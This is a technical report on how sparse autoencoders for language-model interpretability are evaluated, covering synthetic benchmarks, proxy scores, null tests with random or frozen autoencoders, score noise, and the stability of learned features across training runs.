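TopK's 99.9% shows that the features are recoverable. Still, 20 active features in 100 dimensions is very crowded. Suppose that every present feature has strength 1, and that someone who knows the true directions reads off each feature by projecting the activation onto its direction. A present feature gives a reading of 1 on average. Overlaps with the other features add noise with a standard deviation of about

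$$\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45.$$

An absent feature gives a reading of 0 on average, with similar noise. But 3,180 features are absent, so about 40 of them will have readings above 1, compared with about 10 of the 20 present features. Keeping the 20 largest readings would find only about seven of the 20 present features.

An ordinary SAE encoder computes each latent from a single linear projection of the input, so it would often activate the wrong latents here even with a perfect decoder. TopK still learned the correct decoder, presumably because errors on single inputs average out over training.

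Language models are probably less crowded. Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions in its residual stream. If about 200 features are active at a time, as one estimate of the right L0 suggests, the same calculation gives a noise level of about 0.29. Its features are probably also less similar to their nearest neighbours. A formula from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso for random directions gives an average similarity between nearest neighbours of about 0.36 in this dataset, compared with their estimate of 0.15 for a model the size of Gemma-2-2B.

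Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic setting would only be harder, because their synthetic features occur independently and real ones don't. Correlations do cause problems for SAEs, but a realistic setting would also have many more dimensions, which helps. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

The gap between TopK and BatchTopK also makes it hard to generalise from the failures. The two designs differ only in how they apply the limit on active latents, yet TopK recovered almost all the features and BatchTopK almost none. Korznikov and colleagues regard TopK's success as an artefact of the simplified data, because on real activations TopK had no comparable lead over SAEs with random, frozen parts. But the failures could then be artefacts too. The experiment does show that an SAE can explain about 70% of the variance with almost none of the right features.

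### SynthSAEBench: correlated features and hierarchies

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include complications missing from simpler synthetic data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and 34 are present on average, so the calculation above would give a noise level of only about 0.21.

To make features correlated, the generator draws a set of correlated Gaussian numbers, one per feature. A feature is present if its number exceeds a threshold set by the feature's intended firing rate. The threshold is 0.25 for a rate of 0.4 and 3.29 for a rate of 0.0005.

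The generator then arranges 10,880 of the features in a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren. A child can occur only if its parent does, and siblings never occur together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. A child's strength also rises and falls with its parent's.

The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this size to match the shortage of latents they expect in language models. An SAE could therefore reach an MCC of 1 and still have no latent for three quarters of the features. Latents with random directions would score about 0.15 rather than 0, because each has some feature nearby by chance.

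The experiment covered five SAE designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, even though they reconstructed poorly. Raising L0 increased recall but lowered precision.

For comparison, they trained a supervised linear probe for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels for when the feature is present. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974. SAEs are trained without these labels, so one wouldn't expect them to do as well. But the probes' success shows that a single linear readout is enough to detect these features almost perfectly. Noise in the activations therefore can't account for most of the SAEs' errors, though it might in the 100-dimensional data.

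The ranking of designs is less certain. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the same overall pattern when they changed the strength of the correlations, the firing rates and the depth of the hierarchy. When they made feature strengths vary much more, however, the old design with a penalty on the sum of latent values had the best MCC. Korznikov and colleagues ran the benchmark too, with the training settings from their own experiment, and found nearly the opposite:

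| Design | Explained variance, L0 of 20 | Recovery, L0 of 20 | Explained variance, L0 of 100 | Recovery, L0 of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Recovery here is the average cosine similarity between each feature and its nearest latent. Matryoshka ranks last on both measures, and TopK, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not include, ranks first on both. The differences in training and in the recovery score may explain the disagreement, but nobody seems to have traced the cause.

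Korznikov and colleagues take their results as further evidence that an SAE can have high explained variance and still recover features poorly. The absolute values support this, but at an L0 of 20 the four designs rank in the same order on explained variance as on recovery, and at 100 the only difference is a near tie between JumpReLU and BatchTopK. In this set of SAEs, then, reconstruction at a fixed L0 was a good guide to which design recovered features better, but not to how well any of them did.

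### Better reconstruction from the wrong features

Matching Pursuit SAEs are the clearest case where good reconstruction is misleading. They replace the encoder with a search that picks the latent whose direction best fits the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what remains. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments, these SAEs explained the most variance of the five designs but had poor MCC and F1.

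Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then varied the number of dimensions between 256 and 1,536 while keeping the same number of features. With fewer dimensions, features overlap more. As the overlap increased, Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations better, even though its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs reconstructed them less well.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. Go back to 100 dimensions, and take 3,200 random latents that have nothing to do with the features. For a typical activation, the best-fitting latent has a cosine similarity of about 0.35, so subtracting its contribution removes about 12% of the squared length. If later steps did equally well, the share left after 20 steps would be

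$$0.88^{20} \approx 0.08.$$

Later steps will probably do a little worse. Even if each step explained only 10% of the remaining variance, about 12% would be left at the end. So a search through a random dictionary could explain close to 90% of the variance, more than the 71% that trained SAEs reached on the skewed data. When there are many latents relative to the number of dimensions, some latent always points roughly the right way, and a flexible enough search can use this to explain variance even if none of the latents is correct.

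A more powerful encoder gets better reconstruction from the same dictionary, and some of the improvement comes from chance overlaps. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest this is one reason the simple linear encoder has been so hard to improve on.

### Testing the proxy scores

When the dictionary is known, researchers can also test the proxy scores. Chanin used SynthSAEBench to check whether SAEs that recover more of the true features also score better on sparse probing, SCR and TPP. He trained 35 SAEs, one for each combination of five designs and seven L0 values. He also built a perfect SAE, the *oracle*, whose latents write the directions of the 4,096 most frequent features and fire exactly when those features are present. As controls, he used three deliberately damaged SAEs, one with a shuffled decoder and two with random weights.

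Chanin made a synthetic version of each benchmark. For sparse probing, the task is to predict whether a given feature is present. Human concepts may not correspond to single features. "The letter L", for example, might cover separate features for the capital and the lowercase letter. Chanin therefore added tasks that combine two or three features with AND and OR. For TPP, the classes are four sibling features from one of the trees. For SCR, features from different trees replace profession and gender.

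The table gives Spearman correlations across the trained SAEs. A value of 1 means the proxy ranks the SAEs in the same order as the true measure, and −1 means it ranks them in the reverse order.

| Proxy score | Correlation with MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features, 1 latent | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features, 16 latents (standard here) | +0.49 | −0.22 |
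| Sparse probing, combined features, 16 latents (standard here) | +0.82 | +0.46 |
| TPP, 10 latents ablated (standard) | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP, 500 latents ablated | +0.60 | −0.49 |
| SCR, 10 latents ablated (standard) | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 latents ablated | −0.64 | −0.42 |

The "combined features" row covers tasks that mix a feature from the most frequent 4,096 with a rarer one. The other rows use only the most frequent features. The figures for probing with one latent and for TPP with 500 latents come from 15 of the 35 SAEs.

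Sparse probing does best. It doesn't use the latents' decoder directions, so it is a little odd that it tracks MCC more closely than F1. Chanin's explanation is that a probe's threshold can be fitted separately for each latent, so probing doesn't penalise a latent for firing too often, whereas F1 does. Sparse probing also saturates. Probes using 16 latents detected single features with over 99% accuracy in almost every trained SAE, although the SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore get a nearly perfect probing score despite large errors in its dictionary.

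At its standard setting, TPP has no correlation with MCC and a strongly negative one with F1. Even after Chanin added the oracle and the damaged SAEs, which ought to be easy to tell apart, the correlation with MCC rose only to +0.18. TPP correlated more strongly with MCC (+0.42) when the classes were rare features that the SAEs probably had no latents for. He suspects that TPP responds to how the SAE mixes features rather than to how well it recovers them.

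At SCR's standard setting, the oracle scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although the metric otherwise looks acceptable there. A correct SAE therefore need not score perfectly on SCR. This may be because the oracle stores each feature in a single latent, so ablating the ten latents most associated with an unwanted feature also removes up to nine other features, some of which the classifier may need. Ablating 500 latents would do much more damage, which would fit the reversal to −0.64. Choosing SAEs by SCR score in that setting would tend to select the worse ones.

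Some of these correlations may have a simpler cause. For most designs, F1 falls as L0 rises, while MCC stays level or rises slightly. Any score that increases with L0 will therefore tend to correlate positively with MCC and negatively with F1, as TPP with 500 latents does. Chanin counts a proxy as successful if it follows either measure, which is generous because a score could meet this criterion just by increasing with L0.

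He also repeated the test on three variants of the synthetic data. SCR's correlation with MCC at the standard setting was +0.90 when feature strengths varied more, +0.30 when features were half as frequent, and −0.10 when they were one and a half times as frequent. Chanin considers these differences too large to be sampling noise from the tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs, and the correlation between two unrelated rankings of five items has a standard deviation of 0.5. The oracle's low rank is better evidence against SCR because it doesn't depend on a correlation.

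### From synthetic data to language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call their benchmark a lower-bound test. Activations in the synthetic data are exactly sparse sums of fixed directions. This may be only roughly true in a language model, so an SAE design that fails on the synthetic data is unlikely to work on a language model.

This argument holds only if the synthetic data are no harder than real activations in other ways. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they are correlated or how deep their hierarchies go, so nobody can set these quantities correctly. The 100-dimensional data may not meet this condition, since they are probably more crowded than a real model. SynthSAEBench is more likely to be a fair test, because its crowding is based on an estimate for a real model and supervised probes nearly solve it.

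They also point out that SAEs behave on their data much as they do on language models. In both settings, Matryoshka SAEs do well on concept-based scores but reconstruct poorly, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on concept-based scores, and supervised probes beat SAEs. This is some evidence that the synthetic data resemble real activations, though it is weaker because the Matryoshka result did not hold in the rerun by Korznikov and colleagues. The benchmark is also made largely of feature trees, so it may favour Matryoshka SAEs, which are meant to separate general concepts from specific ones, even if language models contain fewer trees.

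A more basic objection is that real features may not be single directions. For example, a network might store the day of the week as a position on a circle, which takes two dimensions. An SAE would have to cover the circle with several latents, and there would be no list of true directions to match them against. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list this among the limitations of their data, along with other structure nobody has thought to model.

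SynthSAEBench concludes that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, and not in the assumption that features are linear, which people often blame when SAEs fail on language models. Its evidence is that SAEs also fail on its synthetic data, where every feature is linear. To the extent that the synthetic data are a fair test, this does seem to show a problem with the SAEs and their training. But it doesn't rule out a problem with the linearity assumption, because SAEs could fail on language models for both reasons, and an experiment with only linear features can't measure how much nonlinear features contribute.

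For the same reason, success on these data would mean less than failure. Even if a future SAE recovered all the features it had room for, which current designs fail to do, it might still do badly on a language model whose features have a different form. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore recommend using synthetic data to develop and diagnose designs, then checking the promising ones on real models.

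### Features without a computation

The generator for these datasets adds up feature directions to make an activation, but no later layer processes the activation and there is no output. The experiments can therefore test only whether latents match features, which is the first level of causal structure, and not claims about variables or connections. Chanin had to leave RAVEL out of this part of his audit because it needs a language model whose answers can change.

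The trees in SynthSAEBench affect only which features occur together in the data given to the SAE. No network computes "golden retriever" from "dog", so there is no computation against which to check an account of the connections between features.

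## Checks on real language models: random baselines and score noise

On a real language model, researchers can't count how many features an SAE got right. They can still run a *null test*, which checks whether an SAE that is bound to get the features wrong scores just as well. If a high score shows that an SAE has learned the network's features, a method that had no chance to learn them should score badly.

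A good score is stronger evidence that a dictionary is correct when wrong dictionaries rarely reach it. Suppose 90% of correct dictionaries and 80% of wrong ones reach some score. Reaching it then multiplies the odds that a dictionary is correct by only $0.9/0.8 \approx 1.1$. If only 5% of wrong dictionaries reached it, the factor would be $0.9/0.05 = 18$.

A wide gap doesn't prove correctness, because the merged dictionary $\{p, p + c\}$ would also easily beat a random one. A narrow gap is informative only if the control lacks the structure in question, and much of the disagreement over the experiments below is about whether it does.

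Some scores fail even an easy null test, in which an untrained SAE replaces the trained ones. For SAEs on image models, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that some scores dropped sharply in this test, but another went up.

### Freezing half of an autoencoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three controls for language models by keeping part of the SAE random:

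- In the *frozen decoder*, the directions that latents write stay at their random starting values. The encoder trains normally, so the SAE still learns when each latent should fire.
- In the *frozen encoder*, the directions that latents read stay random. Training sets only the firing thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, the written directions can move, but after every training step the procedure pulls them back to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

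These controls and ordinary SAEs were trained on the same data with the same settings, mostly at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. At an L0 of 160, the controls scored close to the ordinary SAEs: 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. Latents in the controls also had sensible descriptions, such as words for kindness or expressions about deadlines.

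The probing and RAVEL figures come from different controls. The frozen decoder scored 0.69 on probing and 0.55 on RAVEL, while the soft-frozen decoder scored 0.66 and 0.73, respectively.

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is very unlikely to find real features. They calculate that the chance of any of the 73,728 random starting directions having a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a given feature is below $10^{-315}$. They infer that the SAE does well by combining nearly random directions with tiny adjustments.

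But a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a turn of 37 degrees. If $r$ is a latent's starting direction, the latent may end up at

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u,$$

where $u$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $r$. If a feature $f$ is perpendicular to $r$, training can set $u = f$ and give the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, two unrelated directions typically have a similarity of about $1/\sqrt{2304} \approx 0.02$, so 0.6 is a strong match. If the SAE used whichever latent happened to start closest to $f$, it could reach about 0.67.

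Such a latent could work well in an edit. Raising its value by 1 adds 0.6 along $f$, while the random part adds only about $0.8 \times 0.02 \approx 0.02$ along an unrelated feature that a later layer reads. The latent would therefore affect the rest of the network much like a weaker copy of the correct one. Nobody seems to have checked whether soft-frozen latents end up like this, but the $10^{-315}$ calculation doesn't rule it out.

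Korznikov and colleagues also varied the limit. The next table includes their strictly frozen decoder, which corresponds to a limit of 1. All five SAEs are BatchTopK SAEs whose starting directions were drawn uniformly at random.

| Minimum similarity to the random start | Largest learned component | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (full training) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
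| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

They note that probing and RAVEL scores barely change between 0.80 and 0.95, and infer that the scores are insensitive to what the SAE has learned. But in the last row, removing the final 0.31 of freedom lowers the RAVEL score by 0.12, far more than all the earlier tightening did. This suggests that a small learned component is enough for most of the effect, so the soft-frozen result is poor evidence that random directions are sufficient.

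### What the strictly frozen controls show

The strictly frozen controls avoid this problem. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, averaged over three seeds.

| Score and location | Full training | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, Gemma-2-2B layer 12 | 0.721 | 0.692 | 0.638 |
| Probing, Gemma-2-2B layer 19 | 0.806 | 0.730 | 0.722 |
| Probing, Llama-3-8B layer 16 | 0.766 | 0.689 | 0.713 |
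| RAVEL, Gemma-2-2B layer 12 | 0.720 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| RAVEL, Gemma-2-2B layer 19 | 0.512 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| RAVEL, Llama-3-8B layer 16 | 0.533 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

The frozen decoder loses only a little on probing, as expected, because probing doesn't use the decoder's directions and this control has a trained encoder. Korznikov and colleagues also drew the directions with the same covariance as real activations, so they weren't completely arbitrary.

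The frozen encoder is the better control for probing because its latents fire according to random projections. At layer 12 it scores 0.638, about the same as the best single entry of the raw activation vector (0.65). Full training adds eight points. Probing scores therefore do depend on learned firing patterns, but the gain from learning them is much smaller than a comparison with the guessing score of 0.5 would suggest. Automated interpretability scores are also higher with full training. Only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents scored above 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

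On RAVEL, an intervention that does nothing scores 0.5. At layer 12, the fully trained SAE beats that by 0.22, the one with a frozen encoder by 0.14 and the one with a frozen decoder by 0.05. An SAE with random firing patterns and a learned decoder therefore keeps much of the ability to edit facts, probably the most surprising result in the experiment. In the other two locations, the controls come close to the fully trained SAE because even that SAE scores within 0.04 of doing nothing.

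The strictly frozen controls explained 42–57% of the variance, compared with 81–89% for full training. As in the 100-dimensional example, random directions can explain this much variance without matching any features. The same calculation with 73,728 directions, 2,304 dimensions and 160 steps gives around 70% for an ideal search, and a trained encoder does somewhat worse.

"Match" overstates the results overall. Across all frozen variants, including the soft-frozen ones, full training scored significantly higher in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on RAVEL. With three seeds each, a non-significant difference is also weak evidence that two SAEs are equally good. Still, the results support the modest conclusion that good scores aren't sufficient. Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new SAE design also train the three controls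 and report the gap on each score.

Chanin ran a stricter control, an SAE whose encoder and decoder are both random, and set its threshold so that its L0 matched that of a public SAE for Gemma-2-2B.

| Score | Public SAE | Fully random SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 |
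| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.291 |

Every score fell, though TPP is so noisy that its drop is less than two standard deviations. The automated interpretability score of 0.694 is about what a judge would get by always answering that the latent doesn't fire. RAVEL presumably fell below 0.5 because a random SAE reconstructs so badly that it damages the facts an edit should leave unchanged. The benchmarks can therefore detect an SAE that has learned nothing, but they are worse at detecting one that has learned half of what it should.

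### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Another null test randomises the language model instead of the SAE. A transformer with random weights has learned no concepts, so an SAE trained on it can't find any learned ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with three kinds of random model: one with all weights redrawn at random, one with all weights except the trained token embeddings redrawn, and one saved before training began. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so the same token never had the same vector twice.

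Each latent was scored by having a language model describe it and then showing a judge texts with some tokens marked, so that the judge could decide whether the marks fitted the description. For the largest model, the scores for trained and random transformers overlapped at every layer tested, while the noise control stayed near chance. In smaller models, the random transformers scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores separate trained from random one-layer transformers.

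The noise control suggests where the structure comes from. A random transformer still gives each word a consistent vector and carries it through the residual stream. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by any weight matrix $W$ gives another sparse sum with the same strengths:

$$W\sum_j a_j f_j = \sum_j a_j\,(W f_j).$$

The nonlinear parts of a layer complicate this, but in toy experiments random MLPs preserved sparse structure and perhaps even added some. An SAE trained on a random transformer can therefore find a latent for the word "Paris" that matches real structure in the activations, but the latent describes the text and the architecture rather than anything the model learned.

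Heap and colleagues found a measure that does tell the two kinds of model apart. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, among the texts where it fires most strongly. The entropy

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

is zero if the latent fires on only one token and higher if it fires on many. In trained models it rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers hold more abstract features. In random models it stayed low. The SAEs had found different kinds of latents, but the interpretability score averaged over them without registering the difference. Heap and colleagues accordingly don't claim that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random ones.

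According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, accepted the findings but attributed part of them to the particular scoring pipeline. That is plausible, since a description like "the word Paris" is easy to write and judge, and a pipeline that gave more credit for abstract latents might rank the models differently. Karvonen and colleagues also found a contrary result in chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the data. A rare word is often a concept, whereas a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare or correspond to any single move.

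### Noise from run to run

Small gaps between scores matter only if they exceed the noise. Chanin ran each SAEBench evaluation five times on one public SAE for Gemma-2-2B with about 65,000 latents, changing only the random seed. The seed affects things like which latents are sampled and how the probes train.

If $s$ is the standard deviation over the five runs, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2}\,s$. Because five runs give only a rough estimate of $s$, Chanin used the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which puts the smallest reliable difference at

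$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \cdot \sqrt{2}\,s \approx 3.93\,s.$$

| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Relative to mean | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
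| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

The 23% for TPP is high partly because the score is so small. In absolute terms, TPP with 50 latents is no noisier than SCR with 500. But researchers compare SAEs on these scores, and a difference of 0.05 on either could easily be chance. Similarly, one run each would not be enough to establish the 0.03 gap in one-latent probing between full training and a frozen decoder.

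The two parts of the RAVEL score, Cause and Iso, had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018 across runs, but their average varied by only 0.001. That is possible only if one part rose by almost exactly as much as the other fell. The balance between the two goals seems to have differed between runs, so only the average is reliable.

These thresholds cover only the noise from repeating an evaluation, and training a new SAE adds more. In the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues, the fully trained SAE's RAVEL score at layer 12 had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, so the soft-frozen decoder's lead of 0.008 is well within the variation between seeds.

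### Scores that fall as training proceeds

Chanin also trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and evaluated them at 28 points during training. Most scores rose. TPP rose for all four SAEs with up to ten latents ablated, but fell for all four with 50 or more ablated. SCR fell for both BatchTopK SAEs at its standard setting of ten latents, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

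He treats this as a clear sign that the scores are bad, because it would imply that training makes an SAE worse. But training can make an SAE worse, since wrong features can have a lower loss than the true ones, so SCR might fall because the SAE really has got worse. The trends also begin only after the first 100 million tokens, so they don't show that an untrained SAE would score higher than a trained one. The fully random SAE scored about zero at the standard setting of SCR.

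The two scores' failures on synthetic data strengthen the case against them. Whatever caused the falls, a researcher who selects SAEs by SCR can't assume that a higher value means better features.

### Telling similar autoencoders apart

Researchers rarely need a benchmark to distinguish a trained SAE from a random one. They more often compare two versions of the same design. To test this, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, which differed only in how many nested dictionaries the training sampled at each step. He trained each variant with three seeds and evaluated it repeatedly during training. For each of 34 metrics, he split the variation in scores into three parts:

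$$\text{share}_{\text{variant}} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{snapshot}}}.$$

The numerator of the share is the variation between the four variants' averages. The other terms are the variation between seeds of the same variant and the variation between evaluation points within one training run. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials.

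Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20. Four were basic measurements, such as reconstruction error and the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three were RAVEL and the one-latent and five-latent versions of sae-probes. Standard SCR had a share of 0.09 and one-latent sparse probing had 0.05. On both, a different variant scored best with each of the three seeds.

The 27 metrics aren't necessarily broken, because the four variants might be about equally good at finding features, in which case a metric should fail to separate them. The practical problem is the same either way, because a paper that trains each variant once will still report a winner. The metrics agreed with each other when the SAEs were very different, with an average rank correlation of 0.44 across the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs, but hardly at all on the similar variants, where the average was 0.08.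 These correlations are rough because each group had four SAEs.

### Simple supervised methods

Researchers use null tests to check whether an SAE beats a method that learned too little. They have also compared SAEs with simpler methods that learn from labels. Kantamneni and colleagues tested probing on 113 datasets and found that SAEs mostly did not beat the simpler methods.

Another comparison concerns *steering*, which means adding a direction to the activations to push the output towards some concept. AxBench (2025), a steering benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with two simple alternatives. One is just to ask for the concept in the prompt. The other is the *difference in means*,

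$$d = \bar x^{\,+} - \bar x^{\,-},$$

the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. In Chanin's summary, SAE steering did worse than both, and a report from Google DeepMind the same year found similar weaknesses on a probing task related to safety. DeepMind's title announced that the team was "deprioritising SAE research". The steering result is in dispute: *Methodological disaster zone* mentions a reply to AxBench whose title claims that SAEs can outperform simple baselines after all.

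These comparisons are what matters for controlling a model, but they are less direct evidence about whether latents match features. Prompting doesn't identify any part of the network, so its success at steering can't show that an SAE has the wrong parts. The difference in means does produce a direction, but the network doesn't necessarily use it. In the earlier example of the parent $p$ ("starts with S") and child $c$ ("short"), if texts without "short" rarely contain either feature, the difference in means is close to $p + c$, the merged direction. It might steer better than the correct direction $c$ because it supplies everything that normally accompanies the word.

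The main defence of SAEs is that their purpose is to suggest new concepts, so it isn't fair to require them to beat a probe on concepts that people have already labelled. A probe or a difference in means requires labelled examples, so someone has to think of the concept first. An SAE requires no labels and could find a concept that nobody was looking for. For example, a person could spot the gender latents in the profession classifier just by reading the texts.

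That seems right, but it makes the null tests more important. The first evidence for a newly discovered concept is usually that a latent fires on texts with an obvious common theme, and latents from soft-frozen SAEs and random transformers do this too. A researcher can reduce the risk by treating the latent as a suggestion, then collecting labelled examples and testing the concept with a probe and an intervention. If the latent was spurious, the researcher will have wasted some work. This procedure doesn't help find concepts that are important to the network's computation but have no latent of their own.

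## Repeated training runs: what stability shows

If an SAE finds the features that a network really has, an SAE retrained from different random starting weights should find them too. Researchers can check this on any language model, because comparing two runs requires no ground truth. Variation between training runs is different from the noise in benchmark scores, which comes from evaluating the same SAE more than once.

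### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the latents in an SAE is arbitrary, so the first step is to decide which latents correspond. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between every latent in run A and every latent in run B, and choose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. Suppose each run has three latents with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
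| A2 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.30 |

A2 and A3 are both closest to B2. The best pairing matches A3 with B2 and A2 with B3, because 0.78 + 0.72 is more than 0.75 + 0.30. The MCC between the runs is the average over the three pairs, 0.82. Many papers instead report the number of latents whose match exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, all three latents count as shared, but with 0.8 only A1 does.

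The usual threshold of 0.7 allows an angle of about 46 degrees, which is loose enough to hide absorption. The merged direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ has a similarity of 0.71 with the true child direction $c$, so if one run learns $c$ and another learns the merged direction, the two count as the same latent.

The result also depends on whether the comparison uses the directions that latents write (the decoder) or the ones they read (the encoder). Two runs can agree on the decoder directions but not on the encoder directions, because an encoder has to cancel interference from neighbouring latents. In the small SAE at the start of this report, the latent that writes $(1, 0)$ reads $(1, -0.75)$, where the $-0.75$ only cancels the neighbour that writes $(0.6, 0.8)$. With a different neighbour, the same latent would read a different direction.

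Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, give an extreme example from SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of latents had a decoder similarity above 0.7 with a latent in another run. Only 1.7% passed a stricter test, in which the same latent in the other run had to be the best match for both the encoder and the decoder, with both similarities above 0.7.

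### How many latents reappear

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that SAE training was robust to the random seed, based on two seeds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) applied the strict rule to larger TopK SAEs. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, and found that the two shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

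Even with nine seeds, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside words. Any single SAE therefore probably misses some interpretable latents that another run would find.

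To measure stability latent by latent, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. For latent $i$ of a chosen run, with direction $d_i$, they computed the share of the other 95 runs that contain a similar direction:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{95}\sum_{r=1}^{95}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j\, d_i \cdot d_j^{(r)} \geq 0.7\Big].$$

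The average was about 0.75, but few latents were near it. About 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced this unstable group, but it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied $k$, the number of active latents, in SAEs for Pythia-70M. They trained three seeds per setting on a billion tokens and called a latent stable if it had a decoder match in both other runs. Their results are in the next table with the others.

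| Runs compared | Latents | What must match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia-160M | 32,768 | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2, $k = 64$ | 16,384 | Decoder, in at least 95% of other runs | 52% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, $k = 64$ | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other runs | 64% |
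| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, $k = 128$ | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other runs | 56% |
| Lim and colleagues, Pythia-70M, $k = 256$ | 8,192 | Decoder, in both other runs | 3% |
| Jedryszek and Crook, Pythia-70M | 16,384 | Encoder and decoder | under 2% |

At $k = 256$, about 69% of latents were dead, and even among the live ones only about 16% were stable. The activations have 512 dimensions, so an SAE with 256 active latents is hardly sparse, and the sparsity constraint does little to determine which dictionary it learns.

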